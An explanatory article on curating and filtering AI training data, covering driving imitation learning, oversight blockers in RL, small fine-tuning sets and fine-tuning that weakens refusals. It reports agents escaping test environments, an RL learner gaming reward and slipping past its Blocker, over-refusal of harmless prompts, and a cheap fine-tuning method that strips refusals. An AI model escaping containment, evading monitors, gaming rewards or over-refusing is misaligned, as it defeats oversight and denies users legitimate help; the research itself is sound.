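# Training AI on Smaller, Curated Datasets to Avoid Dangerous Cases, and the Limits of Leaving Them Out

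## Why developers leave dangerous examples out of training

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities from examples: text, images, recordings of driving, genetic sequences, or tasks that they attempt for a score. Developers often leave dangerous examples out. They may drop web pages about growing pathogens, photographs of violence, or recordings of crashes, hoping that a system not trained on such material will not reproduce it or act on it. Data filtering means removing examples according to a rule or a classifier (a model that sorts examples into classes, here mostly "remove" and "keep"). A curated dataset is a training set whose examples people or software selected, rather than took as found.

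Sarah Edwards, the Labour MP for Tamworth, took the idea further at a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026. She asked the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, "why we need to train them on everything in the world entirely". She suggested that public bodies might only want models for very specific tasks, and that this would surely make it easier to contain what the models do. Edwards sits on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which held the hearing as the opening session of its inquiry *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

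### Why training sets are so broad

Language models get their general ability from the breadth of their training data. In testimony published by UK Parliament, Ben Brooks, who gave evidence for a developer to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, explained that the models analyse hundreds of billions or even trillions of words and learn the relationships between words and ideas. They can then apply this knowledge to a wide range of new tasks.

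Edwards is plainly right about some jobs. Software that reads number plates needs pictures of number plates, and its developer can choose every one. The work a public body might give to a language model is harder to limit. A letter about a benefit claim can mention an overdose, a violent partner or a chemical burn, and nobody can list in advance everything such letters will contain. Her own committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drew the same distinction a month later in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writing that frontier AI, the most capable class of models, "can serve many purposes, rather than solely perform a specific task".

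Data filtering is a compromise between these positions, in which the developer keeps a broad dataset but tries to remove the dangerous part. This is hard largely because some knowledge is dual-use. The same page on how a virus enters a cell is useful to a vaccine researcher and to someone planning an attack.

### Where in training the exclusion happens

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, images or sequences. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 150,000 years to get through them, so software has to do nearly all of the work of selecting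 the data.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, often one small enough for people to check by hand. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in a task setting, called an environment, and trains on the reward it earns. Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. A developer can drop documents from pretraining, examples from fine-tuning, or whole tasks from reinforcement learning.

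Developers routinely curate training data in 2026, though most of this curation has little to do with danger. Reflection describes Beam's pretraining data as diverse, curated and high-quality, with special care to preserve text on science, mathematics and code. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has said it filtered training data for its 2026 model Kimi K3.1 Pro as part of an effort to curb the model's hacking ability.

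The more familiar safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Reflection reports that Beam refuses harmful requests, or steers them elsewhere, 88.9% of the time on average, so about one in nine gets through. It complies with 81.5% of harmless requests. Beam is also an open-weight model, which means Reflection publishes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone can run and retrain it. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing and then draw on any dangerous knowledge it has. Filtering is attractive mainly because, if the model never learned that knowledge, removing the refusals doesn't expose it.

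### Three reasons to leave something out

Developers exclude material for reasons that call for different tests of success.

One aim is to keep the model from developing a dangerous capability. A developer who removes text on weaponising a pathogen wants a model that cannot help with it, even if a user gets past every refusal. The right way to test this is to have skilled people try to get the dangerous help out of the model by any means they have.

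Developers also leave out examples of bad conduct to keep a system from copying them. A language model that learns to predict abusive posts also learns to write them, and a driving system that imitates human drivers will imitate the ones who tailgate. But leaving these examples out may also make the system worse at recognising bad conduct, which developers do not want. A model that moderates a web forum, for example, has to recognise insults without insulting anyone. A fair test checks both how the system behaves in ordinary use and whether it can recognise the conduct left out of its training.

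A developer may also want to prevent harm during training. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the system learns by acting. A car that learned about collisions by trial and error would have to crash. A software agent that practises break-ins may reach a computer outside its practice area. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. The developer would often like the system to have a skill such as braking on ice, but leaves it out of training because there is no safe way to practise.

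The same exclusion can therefore serve one purpose and fail another. Suppose a developer deletes every recording of a car in a skid. No car skids during training, and the system does not learn to copy reckless cornering, but it also does not learn how to recover from a skid. That gap is a defect in a driving system, though it would be the goal if the developer were leaving out data about a pathogen.

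### How a filter works and how it goes wrong

The simplest filter is a word list. Software sets aside any document that contains a listed term, such as the name of a dangerous organism. This is fast and takes little computation, and anyone can read the list to see what the filter will do. But the filter ignores meaning, so it will flag a history of the 2001 anthrax letters and miss instructions that use a nickname for a dangerous organism.

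A classifier can account for meaning better than a word list can. To build one, people label a sample of documents as dangerous or harmless, and developers train a small model on the labels to score new documents, for instance between 0 and 1. The developers then choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. Because a classifier takes far more computing than a word search, it makes sense to select suspicious documents with the word list and run the classifier only on those. A biology filter described in a later section worked this way. This method misses dangerous documents that contain none of the listed words, because the classifier never scores them.

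Either kind of filter lets some dangerous documents through and throws some harmless ones away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of a collection of 400 million documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would miss 200,000 dangerous documents and discard 19.8 million harmless ones.

Of the 400 million documents, 4 million are dangerous and 396 million are harmless. The filter removes 3.8 million of the dangerous documents and misses 200,000. It also mistakenly removes 5% of the harmless ones, or 19.8 million. Only about 16% of the 23.6 million documents it removes are dangerous. Even a decent classifier gives this result when harmless documents outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, because a small error rate on the harmless documents still leads to many mistaken removals.

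A developer can shift the balance by moving the threshold. The figures below are again invented, for the same 400 million documents.

| Setting | Dangerous documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Dangerous documents left in | Harmless documents lost | Share of removals that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 1% | 800,000 | 3.96 million | about 45% |
| Middle (the example above) | 95% | 5% | 200,000 | 19.8 million | about 16% |
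| Strict | 99% | 20% | 40,000 | 79.2 million | about 5% |

Whether 200,000 leftover documents matter depends on why developers filtered the data. In the middle setting, these documents make up roughly one in 1,900, down from one in 100. For abusive language, that reduction may be enough to change how a model usually writes. It is less reassuring for a dangerous procedure, because a model could learn it from a handful of complete and accurate descriptions.

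The losses are also uneven, which the percentages don't show. A filter for dangerous biology mostly makes mistakes on harmless documents that resemble dangerous ones, in fields such as medicine, microbiology and public health. If 10 million of the 19.8 million wrongly discarded documents came from a field with 20 million harmless documents, the filter would remove half of that field's harmless documents while shrinking the whole training set by only about 6%. A broad test of general knowledge could easily fail to show the damage.

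### What filtering leaves unchanged

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. It often arises by accident, as when a system trained in one country is sold in another. Developers who filter dangerous cases out of the training data create it deliberately, since those cases still occur just as often in use.

In another example with invented numbers, 10,000 self-driving cars each drive two hours a day in a region where one hour of driving in a hundred is on ice. The developer removes every icy recording from the training set, but the fleet still spends 200 hours a day on ice, using a system that has never seen any. If the developer also removes icy recordings from the test set, the test scores will be excellent but won't measure how well the system drives on ice.

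Misuse differs from a natural hazard such as ice because people deliberately look for gaps in a model's training. Someone who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request, attach a document or try another model, so the excluded case can come up more often in use than it did in the original data.

### Five ways an excluded case comes back

The cases in the later sections fail, where they fail, by one or more of five routes.

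A missed example is a dangerous one that the filter fails to remove. Similarly, a nursery that bans peanuts might overlook a jar of sauce because nobody on the staff can read the label. Better filters miss fewer dangerous examples, but they also remove harmless documents, as the table shows.

With supply at use, the model receives the excluded information while it is working, through a prompt, a document or a search tool. A model that can follow instructions can then use that information, just as a cook who has never made a soufflé can make one from a recipe. Filtering usually leaves this general skill intact, because the model needs it to be useful. As developers connect models to search engines and users' files, more of the excluded information can reach them this way.

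Relearning means that a model acquires the excluded material through training after its release. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can control who retrains it and on what. The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that such models are difficult to control once released. Filtering can still make relearning slower or more expensive if the person retraining the model has to find the data and pay for the computing.

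Reconstruction happens when a model works out an excluded capability by combining general knowledge and skills that developers kept. Critics of filtering see this as its deepest limit. They argue that a model that knows chemistry and reasons well can work out how to make explosives without having read about them, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to remove the chemistry or the reasoning. Defenders of filtering reply that some practical details come only from trial and error in a laboratory, and a model that has never read them cannot simply deduce them. How much protection this gives depends on how well the model reasons, so a filter that works for one model may not work for a more capable successor trained on the same data.

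An unfamiliar situation is a case of the excluded kind that arises in use and that the system was never taught to handle. In the other four routes an excluded capability comes back, whereas here the system lacks one it needs. A system that has never seen a hazard can also carry on as though nothing were wrong, much as a child who learned to swim in a heated pool may not recognise a current as dangerous until it is too late to call for help.

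## Driving systems trained only on safe driving

Self-driving cars often learn from recordings that contain almost no danger. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert driver by predicting, at each moment of a recording, what the driver did next from what the driver could see. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, uses only the recordings, so the model never practises driving during training.

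Developers rarely need to filter accidents out of driving data, because good drivers seldom skid, and a driver who never drifts towards the kerb never has to steer away from it. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, noted that the available recordings of road users often contain typical behaviour but no rare events. A model trained on them has few examples of near-misses or recoveries to learn from.

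### How a small steering error grows

Suppose a recorded driver always stays within 20 centimetres of the centre of the lane (the numbers here are invented). A model trained on the recordings steers slightly wide at a bend and ends up 30 centimetres left of centre. The road now looks slightly different from anything in the training data. In the most similar recordings the driver was holding the wheel straight, so the model does the same, and the car, still pointing slightly left, drifts to 50 centimetres. This view is even less like the training data, so the next steering command is likely to be worse. A human would steer back, but the model has no example of doing so because the driver never needed to.

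A driving system's actions change what it sees next, so its own errors produce a distribution shift. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which photograph comes next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let ε be the average chance, per step, that the model's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert meets. Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then:

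expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The chance of at least one mistake during a drive of T steps is at most Tε, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, at most one drive in ten contains a mistake, but such a drive can have up to 1,000 spoiled steps, so the expected number can reach 100. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive would raise the first number from 100 to 400, but the second only from 0.1 to 0.2.

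The figure of 100 is a worst case, in which all the mistakes happen at the first step and ruin the whole drive. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the model never recovers, the expected extra cost is about 48, which is still hundreds of times higher than 0.1. A system that makes five decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in just over three minutes.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong

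More recordings of good driving may not help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program that was trained on a human player's laps to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, and the program kept falling off. Adding more laps made no difference, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

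Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples in the places that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new model on all of it, and repeat.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds the program no longer fell off the track. The researchers also tried Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator had no examples of standing against an obstacle, so it often got stuck. With DAgger it also got stuck in the early rounds, but DAgger added those moments to the dataset along with the correct action, and the imitator learned to get free.

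Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost under DAgger is at most about uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, the earlier example gives 0.1 plus the constant. When a wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

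This ε also covers the situations the learner gets into, where matching the expert may be harder than in the situations the expert gets into. So the drop from 100 to 0.1 assumes that the model can match the expert equally well in both.

DAgger's drawback on a real road is that a half-trained model has to drive. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real car can't be reset that way. Later versions let the expert take the controls. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots in the real world, describes HG-DAgger, in which a human supervisor decides when to take over, and ThriftyDAgger, in which software signals for help when a situation looks new or risky.

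### When the quadratic growth disappears

The T²ε bound gave behaviour cloning a bad name. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from recordings. They showed that the extra cost need only grow in proportion to T under these conditions:

- The model trains with logarithmic loss, a penalty that becomes very large when the model gave the expert's action almost no chance.
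- The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step of the drive.
- Some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly.

The result is consistent with the older bound. Ross and Bagnell took ε as given and asked what happens when T grows, but longer recordings also contain more examples. With n recordings of T steps each, a model that uses the same parameters at every step trains on nT examples, so ε can fall roughly in proportion to 1/(nT). T²ε is then roughly proportional to T/n. If the model had separate parameters for each step, each set would train on only n examples and the quadratic growth could return.

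Driving meets these conditions poorly. People handle the same junction differently on different days, and a model that works from a simplified picture of the scene may be unable to reproduce what they do. The guarantee also covers only average performance. With 1,000 recorded drives, a hazard that appears in one drive in 10,000 will probably be missing from the data, and the model could fail every time it met that hazard while the guarantee still held. Foster and colleagues' result weakens the claim that small errors must grow into large ones, but it doesn't solve the problem of hazards missing from the data.

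### ALVINN and the shifted camera images

Engineers encountered the recovery problem long before they had a formula for it. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau described training it on 1,200 simulated road images with varied viewpoints and lighting. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network next on a real person's driving, and he warned that it would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

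Pomerleau solved this in a follow-up paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, by creating the off-centre views in software. He pointed out that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover. His software therefore shifted and rotated every camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the person had been aiming for.

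The network learned a road in about five minutes while a person drove at about four miles per hour, and nobody had to drive badly to produce the examples. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches it had not been trained on.

The method covered only the kind of mistake that Pomerleau had thought of. On a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. The training images had included views from the wrong position on the road, but none with the ditch on the left.

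### ChauffeurNet and synthetic collisions

Almost thirty years later, researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, tested imitation with far more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a neural network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, or 26 to 30 million examples, with no real collisions. They left out long periods when the car was stationary, and they removed all highway driving because the network's view reached only 64 metres ahead.

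ChauffeurNet takes an overhead drawing of the scene, with other vehicles shown as boxes, and predicts the path the car should take. When trained by imitation alone, it would get stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street, even though there was room to pass.

The recordings also let a network learn a shortcut. An expert slows down before a stop sign, so a network that receives the car's recent motion as input can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When that network drives by itself, nothing makes the car start slowing, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues prevented this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

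They then added artificial mistakes by moving the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to where the recording ended. They deliberately kept altered paths that ran off the road or into another vehicle. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve habitually.

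But a network trained to imitate every path it is shown will also imitate one that goes through a parked car. The researchers therefore penalized the network when the car's predicted position overlapped another vehicle, left the road or strayed from the intended route. They also tried "imitation dropout", which switched off imitation training for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some related prediction tasks.

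They compared five versions in simulation. All five handled simple cases such as stop signs and red lights. The table shows their results on two harder tests, each with 20 variations.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a bad position on a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hit the car about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| With altered paths | Hit the car about half the time | Recovered in half the cases |
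| With altered paths and penalties | Hit the car about half the time | Recovered in half the cases |
| The same, with imitation counting half as much | Hit the car about half the time | Always recovered |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | Hit the car in 10% of cases | Always recovered |

Altered paths alone gave the network some ability to recover, but didn't stop it from hitting the parked car. Penalties didn't stop it either until the researchers turned imitation off for half the examples. Some of the remaining crashes may have been unavoidable, because in the hardest variations the car approached too fast to get around the parked one. Behind a slow car, the version trained with imitation dropout was sometimes too aggressive in attempting to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. The version that counted imitation half as much did better there.

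Bansal and colleagues also measured how closely each network predicted an expert's path on ordinary recordings. The imitation-only network made smaller errors on this test than the final one, though it drove far worse. During the test, the car was always reset to where the expert had been, so the network never faced the consequences of its own mistakes.

The final version also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs. It couldn't yet do U-turns or cul-de-sacs, and it was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations. The researchers judged it not fully competitive with conventional planning software. They expected the biggest improvement to come from thoroughly exploring rare and difficult situations in simulation.

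### Blocking catastrophes during training

Reinforcement learning lets a system explore, but the system learns to avoid a disaster by causing one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could help a system learn without causing the disaster first. They chose three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

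For about four and a half hours, a human watched a new learner play a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner was about to cause a catastrophe, the human blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalized the learner. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to copy the human's decisions. The Blocker replaced the human for the rest of training, which lasted 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

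In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner played well and caused no catastrophes, while learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learners, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

They also tried penalties without blocking, and the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, a learner that had mastered the game would gradually forget the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and enter it again. Even the learner trained with blocking still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100 games. The Blocker, which had been trained on many attempted catastrophes, was what prevented accidents, and they would have resumed if it had been removed.

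Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the learner repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, apparently because the position looked too different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

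Human time was the bigger obstacle. The researchers estimated it by multiplying three numbers:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours of human time. Once the learner had been trained to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Starting with that learner would have increased the human time to about 110 days, even though the rule was simply to stay away from the bottom of the screen.

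A last-moment correction could prevent every catastrophe in the experiment. The same is true of some road accidents, but when a car enters a bend too fast on ice, it may be too late to prevent a crash before anyone sees a problem. Robot training in 2026 still depends heavily on people to make corrections. According to *UniIntervene++*, existing systems generally rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. The paper's own system gives those jobs to a software agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a backup.

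### Why more driving doesn't fill the gap

The problem that made the Pong experiment expensive is worse in driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argued that the root cause of the safety problem in self-driving cars is that dangerous events are rare, while the situations in which they can occur vary in a huge number of ways. They compared it to detecting a rare disease from complicated medical data.

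Suppose a certain kind of near-miss happens once in every 10,000 hours of driving, a rate invented here for illustration. ChauffeurNet's 60 days of recordings come to 1,440 hours, so the chance that they include even one is about 13%. The fleet of 10,000 cars in the previous section, each driving two hours a day, would have two every day on average.

Even if a dataset contained the event, it would be a tiny share of the data. Five seconds of driving make up about 25 of ChauffeurNet's 26 million examples, or roughly one in a million. A model could get all 25 wrong and still match the driver on 99.9999% of the data. Recording for ten times as long would capture more near-misses, but ordinary driving would increase equally, so the proportion would stay the same.

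Simulation can raise the proportion of dangerous cases in the training data, since a developer can run the same near-miss a thousand times with different speeds and road surfaces. Simulation is easiest to trust when the danger is physical, such as a patch of ice. Saunders and colleagues doubted in 2017 that it would be enough where people are involved, because a simulator would have to predict how people change their behaviour in response to the machine.

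Sarkar and Czarnecki addressed part of this problem by modelling road users as people who make reasonable but imperfect decisions. They tested the model on a large set of real traffic recordings. It can estimate how likely rare events are and generate new ones, which gives developers examples of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. These examples are only as varied as the mistakes the model allows for, so the car's training will still leave out any driver behaviour the model doesn't cover.

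## Teaching good behaviour with a thousand chosen examples

Chatbots learn largely by imitation. After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on pairs of a prompt and a good response until it produces similar responses. This fine-tuning is one part of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. By early 2023, some developers were fine-tuning models on millions of examples.

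In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples would be enough. The team, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The examples totalled about 750,000 tokens. The tireless reader from the first section, who needed 150,000 years to read Beam's pretraining data, would finish them in under two days.

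### How the researchers chose the examples

The researchers wanted varied prompts, with responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. The largest share, 400 examples, came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Half were from scientific and technical communities and half from others, such as cooking and travel. The researchers picked high-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if its score was at least 10. They then used software to remove answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

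Another 200 examples were how-to articles from wikiHow. Reddit was harder to use because jokes there often get more votes than useful answers, so the researchers picked 150 pieces of creative writing from it by hand. They took 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks and wrote the last 200 themselves. The set contained little harmful material mainly because the researchers had looked for good answers in well-moderated places, as none of these rules targeted dangerous content.

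Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as Google's Bard's 58% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Further tests on a smaller LLaMA model were consistent with this. Screening the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the model's score by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many screened answers made no difference. In another test, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies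 in long chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still recommends LIMA's approach, and adds that fewer but more diverse examples reduce the risk of bias from an unbalanced dataset. Whether they do depends on which situations they cover.

### Thirteen examples of refusing

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious to any degree. The researchers wrote responses to these that refused some or all of the request and explained why.

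LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, or 80%. Ten of the 30 had malicious intent, and LIMA handled six of those safely, compared with 18 of the other 20. Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate, so a model that scores six out of ten could have a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The test also didn't include a model trained without the 13 safety examples in LIMA's training data, so it is unclear how much they helped.

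LIMA was more likely to give an unsafe response when the user's bad intent was implied than when it was explicit, though Zhou and colleagues published no separate counts for the two kinds. It refused an explicit request for a celebrity's address. In a test where the intent was implied, the user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and wanted to slip something into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it.

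That response began in the first person, like a forum post, although the researchers had removed first-person answers from their Stack Exchange examples. LIMA had probably learned both the facts about the drug and the chatty style in pretraining, as one should expect if the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is right. Leaving harmful examples out of fine-tuning doesn't remove knowledge the model already has.

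A small, clean dataset teaches tone better than refusal because nearly every example demonstrates the tone. LIMA's training set had close to a thousand helpful responses in a similar style and 13 full or partial refusals. Harmful requests also vary more than polite answers do. If there were, say, 200 kinds of harmful request, 13 examples could cover at most 13 of them, and the model would have to recognise the other 187 by their resemblance to those. A blunt request for help with a crime resembles other blunt requests, but the question about the dog looks like a request for pet advice.

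Collecting more top-rated answers would not fill this gap, because a cookery forum, for example, seldom has a malicious question with a well-written refusal as its top answer. Extra laps similarly did not help the program that kept falling off the kart track.

### Eighty examples at OpenAI

OpenAI had already changed a model's behaviour with an even smaller dataset. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) worked with GPT-3, a family of models that sometimes produced slurs and racist stereotypes. They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. In the human characteristics category, for instance, it should treat beauty as subjective.

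They then wrote 80 questions, which a professional writer answered in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and technology, and the other ten covered categories where the model had done badly. PALMS resembled DAgger in using the model's own failures to choose what to add to the dataset next.

Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to test whether good writing on any subject would improve the model. They gave every model 40 test questions. Human raters scored how well the answers matched the written positions, and software scored their toxicity. The models trained on the 80 answers did best on both measures. The control models' answers were more toxic than theirs but less toxic than the original GPT-3's. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, improved the most and stayed within 1% of its original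 accuracy on 12 of 18 tests of general ability.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a question in the training set, so the model was applying the positions to new topics. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on similar text from pretraining, which would fit the hypothesis that Zhou and colleagues proposed two years later. Solaiman and Dennison also pointed out that, because GPT-3 was trained on so much text, this method could in theory teach it nearly any position, presumably including bad ones.

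Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism, and fine-tuning replaced some derogatory associations with new stereotypes. The human ratings measured agreement with a written position, not whether a model would refuse to help with a crime.

### Adding refusals to an ordinary dataset

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested refusals directly. They started with 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of general requests with machine-written answers. They then added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions, each with a safe response, usually a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe responses, and the researchers reviewed them.

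A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained without safety examples, gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding even 100 safety examples reduced the harm, and adding 500 to 1,000, roughly 2% to 5% of the training set, reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

The protection depended on wording. When the safety examples were questions, such as how to break into a house, the model was more likely to comply with orders, such as to write a guide to doing so. A model with no safety training would typically disagree with a hateful claim when asked its opinion but argue for the claim when told to, so a safety test made up only of opinion questions would have missed the problem.

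Training on too many refusals caused a different problem. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests that sounded dangerous. If so, this was another gap in coverage, because a model trained on words such as "shoot" and "kill" mostly in requests it should refuse may learn to refuse any request that contains them. The dataset should therefore include harmless questions about shooting photos and killing weeds as well as requests to refuse.

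The researchers tested only direct requests, and they expected expert attackers to find ways around the refusals.

### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

Further fine-tuning can also make a model lose refusals it has already learned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that had already been through refusal training, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a customer might. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Another ten examples, which trained the models to put obedience first, had much the same effect, and a toxicity filter would not have caught them because they contained no toxic text.

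Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on ordinary datasets, including Alpaca and a similar one called Dolly. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the responses. The ordinary data also weakened the models' refusals, though less than the deliberate attacks did. A company that adapted a chatbot for schools could weaken its refusals by accident and have no reason to check.

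They suggested two possible causes. The model may forget its earlier safety training as new training changes its parameters, or being helpful may conflict with refusing harmful requests, so that training for one weakens the other. Later sections explain how fine-tuning can also undo safeguards in image generators, and how data that looks harmless can pass on harmful traits.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that favours the second cause. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model had become more likely to comply with both kinds.

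The researchers used this finding to look for the training examples responsible. They took 100 harmful prompts, paired each with one response that complied and one that refused, and calculated a direction, v:

v = average activation for complying − average activation for refusing

They then scored each ordinary training example:

score = (activation for the example's response − activation for the model's own response) · v

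The dot product measures how far the difference points along v. A high score means the example's response leans further towards complying than the model's own would, so training on it should push the model that way. Generating the model's own response to every prompt would be slow, so the researchers estimated that response's activation from the last token of the prompt. This filter for harmless data still needed a hundred harmful requests, with harmful answers, to identify what to remove.

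For the main test, they drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the highest-scoring fifth of each set, and fine-tuned on the remaining 8,000. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After all 10,000 examples | After the filtered 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
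| Llama3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

Qwen2.5 still gave harmful responses 51.25% of the time after training on the filtered Dolly data. The table omits Qwen2.5 with Dolly because the published results for the unfiltered data duplicate a row for Llama3.

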